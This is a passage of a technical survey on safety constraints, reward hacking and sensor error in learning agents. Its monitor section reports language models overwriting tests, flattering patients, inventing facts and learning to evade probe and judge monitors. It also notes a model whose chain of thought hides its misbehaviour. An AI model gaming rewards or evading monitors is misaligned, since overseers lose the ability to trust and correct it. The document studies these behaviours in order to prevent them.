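One remedy is to prevent selection from concentrating on a few high-scoring answers. Let $\pi_0$ be the distribution of answers that pass the check before any ranking, and let $\kappa$ be the share of unsafe answers in it. If the system returns answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, its concentration relative to this reference is

$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

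$C$ equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as $\pi$ puts more weight on answers that are rare in the reference. $C-1$ is known as the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence). Wachi and colleagues prove that

$$\bigl|P_\pi(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\bigr| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

If 2.5 percent of the survivors are unsafe and $C=2$, at most 18 percent of the returned answers are unsafe. This bound does not depend on the number of candidates, $N$, as long as $C$ stays limited. But returning the highest-scoring of $M$ survivors gives a $C$ of about $M/2$, which grows without limit as $M$ increases. With 2.5 percent of survivors unsafe, the bound reaches 100 percent at about 80 survivors.

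The proposed method, *constrained pessimistic sampling*, clips the reward scores to a fixed range and draws a survivor at random. Survivors below a cutoff are never drawn, and above it the chance of being drawn rises in proportion to the score. A parameter $\beta$ keeps $C$ below $1 + (\text{range of scores})/\beta$. In the simulated example with $\beta=1$, the failure rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 percent for every $N$ up to 8,192. The theory guarantees only that the failure rate in this setting is at most 34 percent, so the guarantee is a poor guide to typical performance. With $\beta=0.02$, which allows much more concentration, the failure rate at the largest $N$ was 15 percent.

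The method cannot identify which of the answers that pass the safety check are unsafe. It also limits selection for high reward whether that selection helps or harms safety. With Skywork, whose ranking favoured safe answers, the method failed in 8.7 percent of cases at $N=256$, compared with 6.8 percent for taking the highest-scoring answer.

An older proposal with the same aim is *quantilisation*, by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility and, instead of choosing the best one, picks at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any non-negative cost function, known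 or unknown, the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution.

If 2.5 percent of the answers that pass a safety check are unsafe, picking at random from the top tenth of them by reward would return an unsafe answer at most 25 percent of the time. The χ² bound for the same procedure is looser, at 49 percent, because it limits only an average of the probability ratios, while quantilisation limits every ratio.

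*when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy gives a better guarantee against unknown harms, and adds conditions under which quantilising makes sense. Whatever the utility function leaves out must only be able to make the outcome worse. If it can also bring unlimited benefits, the base distribution's average might be acceptable only because of rare great successes, and a quantiliser could lose those while keeping the harms. In that case, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If the hidden harm has a known maximum, choosing the action with the highest utility may be preferable.

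According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top tenth of actions in each of three successive decisions can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. A harm that needs all three steps may therefore become 1,000 times as likely.

### Limits over many steps

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) apply the idea to agents that act over long periods. They define reward hacking differently from Skalse and colleagues. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy does. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes the reference policy as the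 kind of behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which some cars are autonomous. The true goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that traffic flows freely on the highway while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The designer did not account for this when choosing the proxy because human drivers almost never do it.

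Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Write $G$ for the new policy's gain in true return over the reference policy and $\tilde G$ for its gain in proxy return, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The researchers prove that

$$G \ge \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Returns here are averages per step, and $\chi^2$ is the same divergence as before, now calculated from how often each policy visits each state-action pair. For example, if $r=0.8$, $\chi^2=1$ and the proxy return has risen by one standard deviation, the true return has risen by at least half a standard deviation. One way to use the bound is to train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty for $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker.

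Developers of language models usually penalise something else, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the actions of the new policy and those of the reference. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in the traffic environment and four others, where agents set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient, answered as a chatbot, and watered tomatoes in a simple grid world. The numbers below are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

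| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked its reward in every environment. With the χ² penalty, it improved on the reference policy in every environment. The KL penalty prevented the collapse but gave no real improvement in the pandemic or insulin tasks. In the insulin task, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time hardly differs from the reference in any single action, but over many steps the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. For the chatbot,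 which gives one response per prompt, limiting actions and limiting visited states are equivalent.

The comparison uses the penalty weight that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer who does not know the true reward can't choose the weight this way, although the χ² penalty also worked well over a wider range of weights.

The KL penalty is also weak against rare outputs. To return only answers from a group that makes up 2.5 percent of the reference, a system needs a KL divergence of just $\ln 40$, or about 3.7. Choosing the best of 256 candidates can already produce a divergence of up to 4.5, by a formula that Wahi quotes. Wahi also points out that distance from the reference does not alone determine how vulnerable a system is, since a small shift may concentrate on a nearby exploit. Even for much rarer groups, the required divergence rises only with the logarithm of the rarity.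 If reward errors have a heavy tail, the extra reward from very rare outputs can grow faster than the divergence, which is why *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that a KL penalty does not solve the problem.

### Faults in the reference

Limits on a language model's outputs require only the model's own probabilities or samples, with no outside sensor. Limits on visited states are harder to apply. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train an additional neural network to estimate the divergence, and a robot would also need sensors to detect which states it visits. Under all of these limits, staying close to a reference that produces unsafe behaviour preserves that behaviour.

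*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a good imitation of a trustworthy person can be a poor reference. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but a model that imitates the person gives it a small probability. The person's behaviour is then close to the model's. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never would.

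An imitator should leave such probabilities above zero, because the person might take any of many actions in a situation that the training data does not cover. An agent that seeks reward can then choose whichever of those actions gets the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours simple ones. After a simple event that has never happened before, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward at a small KL divergence from the imitator. The size of that divergence depends on the complexity of the event and of the goal. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and they show that this happens extremely slowly.

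Real language models are not ideal imitators, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The researchers therefore trained an agent with a penalty for departing from the language model Mixtral 8x7B, and found that the agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. Instead, they propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. They could not test this proposal because its exact form would take too much computation to run.

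### Underestimated cost in constrained learning

Something similar happens in constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the agent's expected total cost. The cost that will follow an action isn't known in advance, so a neural network called a *cost critic* is trained to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, a policy can exceed the limit even though its estimated cost is within it.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) explains why the critic tends to underestimate costs. When a policy exceeds the cost limit, the algorithm favors actions with lower estimated costs, so it tends to pick those whose costs the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four, so it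 averages 9. The critic then learns from its own low estimates, which spreads the error to earlier actions.

To measure the bias in two established algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, the researchers compared the critic's estimates with the actual cost averaged over 1,000 runs of the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low across several simulated environments. The simulator supplied the exact cost of every step, so sensor error did not cause the bias.

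The bias arises from minimising the estimated cost, so it would exist even without any reward. The reward makes it more dangerous because the agent selects high-reward actions that break the constraint but look acceptable. The measurements show only that the estimates are too low, not how much of the excess cost comes from the reward favouring underestimated actions. An experiment like the exchange of Beaver for Skywork, with the critic held fixed, would help separate the reward's effect from that of the bias alone.

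Other researchers have found the same bias. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that SAC-Lag, an algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies, severely underestimates costs and complies poorly with constraints. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still name biased cost estimates as one of two causes of constraint violations in such methods.

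*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why estimation errors matter more for cost than for reward. Errors in the estimated reward are harmless if they don't change how the actions rank, but the estimated cost has to be correct in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit.

Most remedies make the critic pessimistic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), an early example, trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so that actions are rated as less safe when the critics disagree. This permits fewer policies. Because the method relies on disagreement among the critics, it would also miss an error that they all share.

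Gao and colleagues instead store the unsafe states that the agent has visited and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. This brought the estimated cost close to the true cost and greatly reduced violations in eight simulated tasks. Adding the same amount to every state worked less well. A fixed addition of 5 produced more violations than one of 3, so a larger margin is not always safer.

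## What happens when the check's verdict is used in training

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the check reports a violation can teach an agent to avoid violations on its own, which helps if no filter will run after training. But the agent may instead learn to break the rule in ways the check misses.

### Turning a constraint into a price

The *Lagrangian* combines the expected return $J(\pi)$ and the expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$, which has the limit $d$, in a single number:

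$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

For a fixed $\lambda \ge 0$, $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the agent learns from reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of constraint violation.

The right price depends on the environment, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it during training. After each batch of experience, it compares the measured average cost $\hat J_C$ with the limit:

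$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and $\eta$ is 0.01, $\lambda$ rises by 0.15. If the cost later falls to 20, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05.

Because this rule adds up past violations, it reacts late. The agent exceeds the limit while the penalty weight $\lambda$ is still too low, and then $\lambda$ overshoots and makes the agent too cautious. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses a method from control engineering to make $\lambda$ also depend on how far the agent is over the limit now and whether that amount is rising or falling. This reduces the swings, but *CSPO* (2026) notes that it gives the designer more settings to tune. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists oscillation as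 a weakness of the simple rule and proposes a smoother one.

Sometimes no fixed penalty weight produces the intended behaviour, even with perfect measurements. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing at random between the two options at every step solves the task.

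Suppose a step at the base earns a reward of 1 and a step in either region earns $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends too little time in the regions. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it enters a region and never leaves. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so training doesn't favour the right one. Using a different $\lambda$ for each region only makes the agent favour one of them. The researchers make $\lambda$ visible to the agent and keep adjusting it after training, so that the agent switches between policies and meets the requirements in the long run.

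The proof assumes that the measured averages are correct in expectation. If the agent learns to commit violations where the sensor does not register them, the measured average $\hat J_C$ can drop below the limit $d$. The algorithm then lowers the penalty weight $\lambda$, which reduces the penalty for violations that the sensor does register.

### Violations that are worth the price

A penalty can also fail when the check is perfect. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes an architecture for enforcing rules on AI agents that use software tools, and gives a small example to show why penalties cannot generally replace hard rules. An agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the risky action earns $G$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it breaks the rule and incurs a penalty $M$. The agent does better on average by taking the risk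 if

$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}.$$

If a risky action gives a reward of 10 when it doesn't break the rule and a penalty of 1,000 when it does, taking it raises expected reward whenever the probability of a violation is below about 1 in 101. At 1 in 200, each risky action adds 4.95 on average, so an agent that maximises reward will keep taking the risk until it breaks the rule, which takes 200 attempts on average.

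For every finite penalty, some violation is rare enough to be worth risking. Besanson claims only that such cases exist, not that penalties always fail. If the designer knows that the probability is 1 in 200, a penalty of 2,000 is enough. But the probabilities of rare violations are often unknown, and a short training run may contain no violations.

Very large penalties also cause numerical problems, because they dwarf the rest of the reward. *CSPO* describes a common fix, which is to divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$. This keeps the numbers in a manageable range, but at $\lambda = 2{,}000$ the task reward shrinks to 1/2,001 of its original value, so the agent may learn little about the task.

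Besanson's alternative is to track violations separately from reward and set their limit to zero, which rules out the risky action however much reward it brings. If the algorithm enforces that limit by adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$, each recorded violation raises $\lambda$ and nothing lowers it, so it eventually becomes large enough to deter the action. But the agent has to commit violations before that happens, whereas a filter with a correct model would have blocked the first one.

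AlphaEvolve is a system that repeatedly rewrites a program to raise the program's score. Google Cloud's guide *Reward hacking prevention* warns that if the score includes a penalty for breaking a constraint, the system may still score higher by ignoring the constraint. The guide advises users to raise the penalty substantially and, if that fails, to state in the problem description that solutions breaking the constraint are invalid regardless of score. It also recommends returning no score for programs that contain certain forbidden functions.

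### A cleaning robot that covers dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a penalty on an agent that could make its sensor give misleading readings. The agent is a simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt and one of which contains a disposal bin. It has 40 steps and can carry one unit of dirt at a time. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells without visible dirt. The true reward counts the units of dirt that reach the bin.

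The robot can exploit the difference in two ways. It can cover dirt with a rug, or it can pick dirt up and never deliver it. Osei defines a cost of 1 for each of these. Every unit of dirt then contributes to the totals as follows:

| What happens to the dirt | Proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
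| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same holds for the totals of any run:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}.$$

The robot trained on the proxy alone covered two units of dirt and delivered none. A second robot, trained with a penalty of $\lambda = 2$ for each unit of cost, covered nothing and delivered two units. Both ended with a sensor score of 23, so the score did not show which robot had cleaned.

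The paper states that the second robot neither covered nor abandoned dirt, but its figures include a cost of 1 for that robot. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have been carrying an undelivered unit when time ran out. The first robot's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its score started at 20 and ended at 23, so three units were no longer visible, but the paper lists only two when it checks the identity. A third unit that was picked up and never delivered would explain the difference, and the identity would still hold.

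Besides receiving the penalty, the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the first robot's level. The penalty alone may therefore stop the covering without teaching the robot to deliver. Osei trained and tested both robots on a single fixed layout and makes no claim about other layouts.

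A larger limitation is that the simulator reports the cost perfectly. Anyone who knows the proxy reward and the cost can use the identity to subtract one from the other and get the true reward, so the cost signal supplies exactly the information that the cheap sensor lacks. In a real home, the designer would need a second sensor to detect dirt under a rug, and that sensor would sometimes miss it.

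This calculation, which is not Osei's, shows how much such misses matter. Covering a unit of dirt earns 1 point, and the robot loses 2 if the second sensor detects the covered dirt. If the probability of detection is $p$, covering earns $1 - 2p$ on average, which is more than leaving the dirt alone earns whenever $p$ is below one half. Delivering the dirt still earns a full point, so the incentive to cover is greatest for dirt that the robot has no time to deliver. For covering to lose points on average, the penalty has to exceed $1/p$, so a detection rate of 10 percent would require a penalty of more than 10.

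This calculation assumes that every act of covering is equally likely to be detected. Suppose instead that the second sensor always detects covering on nine tenths of the floor and never on the rest. Its average detection rate is 90 percent, far above one half. Yet covering dirt in the unmonitored tenth always earns the full point, however large the penalty is.

### Random and systematic errors in a monitor

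*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, tests this difference with a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers built three environments in which the model learns to hack its reward without any prompting to do so:

- In the coding environment, the model earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, but it can overwrite the tests.
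- In the medical environment, it earns full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.
- In the biography environment, the reward puts too much weight on detail, and the model learns to invent facts.

Each experiment was repeated ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. In the coding environment, the model hacked its reward in all ten of the runs that had no monitor.

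The researchers then added two monitors that flag suspected hacks: a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a *judge* (a larger language model that reads the answer). A flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct solution earns. For comparison, they simulated monitors with purely random errors by flipping some of the true labels.

Most runs in the coding environment still ended in hacking when the monitor was a real one, either the probe or the judge. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as the real monitors at preventing hacking and preserving coding ability, even though the real monitors had similar or higher accuracy before training. During training, the models learned to exploit systematic errors in the real monitors.

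Accuracy alone is a rough basis for this comparison, because monitors with the same accuracy can miss different numbers of hacks. A program that passes the tests earns 3.5 points, and a failed attempt that still runs earns 0.5. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with the 90 percent monitor, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, given that honest attempts succeed about 35 percent of the time. The other rows below apply the same arithmetic to the 70 percent monitor and to the error rates the researchers measured for the real monitors before training.

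| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Before the model had adapted to either monitor, hacking earned slightly more reward than honest work under the judge and much more under the probe. Part of the 90 percent monitor's advantage therefore comes from flagging more hacks. The 70 percent monitor is a better test of the effect of randomness, because its results were at least as good as those of the real monitors even though hacking earned more reward under it, relative to honest work, than under either of them.

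In the three runs where the researchers measured it, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent during training. Accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which judge would stay accurate. A more capable judge, GLM 5.1, started with almost the same accuracy but lost less of it. The model trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for the model trained with the original judge.

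### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

The developer can drop a flagged answer from training instead of penalising it. In these experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A penalty pushes a flagged answer below the average, so the model learns to avoid answers like it. Dropping the answer removes it from the comparison, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The model then learns less about what the monitor flags, but also less about what the developer wants.

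Dropping answers labeled as hacks from training failed to prevent hacking in four of ten runs, even with perfect labels. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it passed the overwritten tests without solving the problem. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training with full reward. Overwriting therefore became more common, and hacking followed.

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier study by the same researchers with three runs per setting, also found that penalties prevented hacking better than dropping flagged answers did. Hacking exceeded 20 percent in one run with penalties and in four with dropping. But at equal monitor accuracy, the models trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more of the coding problems. When the monitor flags good code by mistake, a penalty discourages the model from writing such code, whereas dropping only wastes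 the example. Dropping too many answers is also harmful. In one run the monitor flagged more than half of the answers, and the few hacks it missed then dominated what the model learned.

In the later study, dropping the answers that the probe flagged kept training from degrading the probe, but the models still found hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping the answers that the judge flagged did not help.

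Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking, and the model did not need to evade the monitor, because hacking still increased its reward after the penalty, as in Besanson's example. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively but gave the model more incentive to evade the monitor. When the maximum penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution and rose with the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem. Google Cloud's advice to raise the penalty therefore works better for constraints that a program can check exactly than for those that a learned monitor has to judge.

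Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitors in the other two environments. They flagged more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with dropping. In the medical environment, both versions reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. These results all come from one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning, so they may not carry over to larger ones.

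### Keeping a check out of training

A developer can also keep a check out of training and use it only to test the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the advantage with a thought experiment. Suppose 10 percent of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

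This holds if the developer trains each model without using the test, discards those that fail, and tries another method. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably teach misaligned models to pass. A pass is then almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned stays near 10 percent. The 50 percent figure follows from the assumptions, while the 10 percent figure is an informed guess about how training behaves.

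A developer who keeps the test out of training has to train more models. With these numbers, only 18 percent of models pass, so getting one that does takes between five and six complete training runs on average. The test also has to distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones well. If only 1 percent of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2 percent. One commenter objected that the training methods may well succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps little. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who chooses the next method based on earlier results starts to select for the test's errors. Picking the highest-scoring answer has the same effect without any training.

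The reply *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues against a general rule, because ordinary training objectives already correlate with many measures of alignment. The choice is therefore which checks to train on and which to hold in reserve. Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes a related case for checks that read a model's activations. Nanda argues that all training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour, and that activations might reveal what outputs do not, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched. He also expects training against a check to work better when the model has an easy honest alternative, because evading the check then only has to be harder than learning the alternative. A critic replied that if training removes the signs of misbehaviour from the activations, developers may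 have no deeper evidence left to examine.

In the study by Wong and colleagues, training against one judge also reduced the accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, by 30 to 34 percent. A developer who penalised answers with one judge and kept another in reserve would have lost much of the protection of both. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have stayed accurate. Training against a probe, by contrast, degraded that probe and one that read a nearby layer of the network, but not those that read more distant layers. A check held in reserve is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence from the one used in training.

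One candidate is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but that researchers worry changes in training could make it less informative. Whatever the cause, this has since happened with OpenAI's Astra model, whose reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Developers who hold this check in reserve therefore have to measure its reliability again for each new model.

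## Inaccurate, faulty and corrupted sensors

A filter with an exact rule, such as a minimum distance, avoids the misjudgements of a learned check, but it can still fail if its sensors are wrong. Noise, wear, poor calibration or interference by an outsider can cause sensor errors even if the agent does nothing to the sensors.

Suppose a vehicle travels towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/2a = 100/10 = 10$ metres to stop. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the filter has to brake when the measured distance falls to 10.5 metres, because the true distance may then be only 10. If the sensor actually reads 2 metres too far, the error is more than the filter allows for. The wall is then 8.5 metres away when the sensor shows 10.5, and the vehicle hits it at $\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 8.5}$, or about 3.9 metres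 per second, even though the rule was correct and the brakes worked.

The impact speed depends on how far the error exceeds the allowance. Here the excess is 1.5 metres, and $\sqrt{2 \cdot 5 \cdot 1.5}$ gives the same 3.9 metres per second. Because of the square root, even an excess of 10 centimetres leaves the vehicle moving at 1 metre per second when it reaches the wall. A sensor that froze at 12 metres would never trigger the brakes, and the vehicle would hit the wall at full speed.

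A safety margin for sensor error works only if the designer knows the largest possible error. For a neural network that interprets camera images, the designer may know only how often it is wrong, not how large its errors can be, and a broken sensor can output any value.

### Margins for a known error

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) derives the margin for control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety measure $h$ may fall as the system nears the edge of its safe set.

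Their filter receives an estimate $\hat x$ that differs from the true state $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. The action $u$ has to satisfy the barrier condition in the true state, but the filter can compute the condition only for the estimate. Three parts of the condition depend on the state: how $h$ changes without intervention, how the action affects $h$, and the permitted rate of decrease, $\alpha(h)$. Let $L_f$, $L_g$ and $L_\alpha$ be the most that each part can change when the state changes by one unit. The error can then worsen the condition by at most $\epsilon(L_f + L_\alpha + L_g\lVert u\rVert)$, so the filter subtracts that amount in advance:

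$$\nabla h(\hat x)\cdot\bigl(f(\hat x)+g(\hat x)u\bigr) - \epsilon\,\bigl(L_f + L_\alpha + L_g\lVert u\rVert\bigr) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

If there is always an action that satisfies this condition with a little to spare, $h$ is a *measurement-robust control barrier function*. Dean and colleagues prove that the system stays in its safe set as long as every action meets the condition, the actions vary smoothly enough with the measurements, and the error never exceeds $\epsilon$.

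In the earlier car example, the ordinary filter let the car hold its speed because the sensor showed 50 metres instead of 44. Suppose the designer allows for an error of 6 metres in the distance and the other measurements are exact. The distance affects only $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, so $L_\alpha = 0.5$, the other two constants are zero, and the margin is 3. The condition becomes $-5 - 2u - 3 \ge -5$, or $u \le -1.5$, which is the braking that the true distance requires. The drawback is that the car brakes just as hard when the gap really is 50 metres. If the sensor showed 56 metres when the gap was 44, the error would be twice the allowance and the filter would again let the car hold its speed.

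In many systems the effect of an action also depends on the state, so $L_g$ is above zero and larger actions need a larger margin. In some states, a stronger correction can increase the required margin by more than it improves safety. No action helps there, so the system has to be safe without intervention. States with no permitted action therefore become more common as measurements get worse.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. The largest error in the measurement-robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the proof did not strictly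 cover that run, although the Segway stayed safe. The researchers also estimated the constants $L_f$, $L_g$ and $L_\alpha$ by sampling, which could underestimate them.

In practice, the hardest part is finding $\epsilon$. Evaluations of learned models usually report an average error, but the proof needs a limit that holds in every state the system may enter. Dean and colleagues use a simplified model in which the error at a given state is at most

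$$L r + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples within a distance $r$ of that state, $L$ describes how much the examples can differ from it, and $\sigma$ reflects noise in their labels. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second term. Training data should therefore be densest where the filter can tolerate the least error, which may not be where the vehicle spends most of its time.

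The method also assumes that every measurement contains enough information to determine the state, which is false when a camera misses a person altogether.

### Perception that is usually right

A neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from images may locate it correctly on the taxiway in most images but put it on the opposite side in a few. A safety margin wide enough for the worst images would forbid almost every action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a shield that accounts for the network's uncertainty about each image.

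Their test case is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They collected 5,500 images in a simulator, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft. The network sorts each image into one of 15 states, which combine five positions across the taxiway with three headings.

The shield uses *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single guess about the state with a set of guesses. Engineers run the network on calibration images whose true states they know and record the probability it gives to the true state in each. They then choose a cutoff that this probability meets in, for example, 95 percent of the images. In operation, the set contains every state whose probability meets the cutoff. If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with a probability of at least 95 percent.

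The conformal shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield would permit it in every state in the set. Sometimes no action qualifies. For example, an aircraft has to turn right if it is at the left edge and pointing left, but has to turn left if it is at the right edge and pointing right. If the set contains both states, the aircraft is *stuck*. Scarbro and colleagues count this separately from failure because a taxiing aircraft can stop or hand control to a person. In flight, getting stuck could be as dangerous as a wrong action.

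A higher confidence level makes the sets larger, so the aircraft leaves the taxiway less often but gets stuck more often. At 95 percent confidence, the conformal shield could complete more runs than a shield that used only the network's single best guess. At 99 and 99.5 percent, it completed fewer because the aircraft got stuck so often.

### How small risks add up

Scarbro and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an agent with perfect perception, whose only uncertainty is how its actions turn out. Suppose the shield limits the risk of each action to $\lambda$ over a set number of steps, like the probabilistic shields that Könighofer and colleagues describe. If the agent starts safely and never gets stuck, the probability of an accident within $n$ steps is at most

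$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, this bound reaches 63 percent after 1,000 steps. A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in under two minutes. To keep the bound at 1 percent over the same number of steps, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.00001.

Most systems will have less risk than the bound, because few of their actions carry the maximum permitted risk. But the researchers construct a system whose risk equals the bound, so no smaller bound holds for every system. For the same reason, making the shield look further ahead does not improve the guarantee in general, although it may help a particular system. In the taxiing experiments, $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3, so even with perfect perception, the bound on risk after 30 steps would have been at least 96 percent, which is almost no guarantee.

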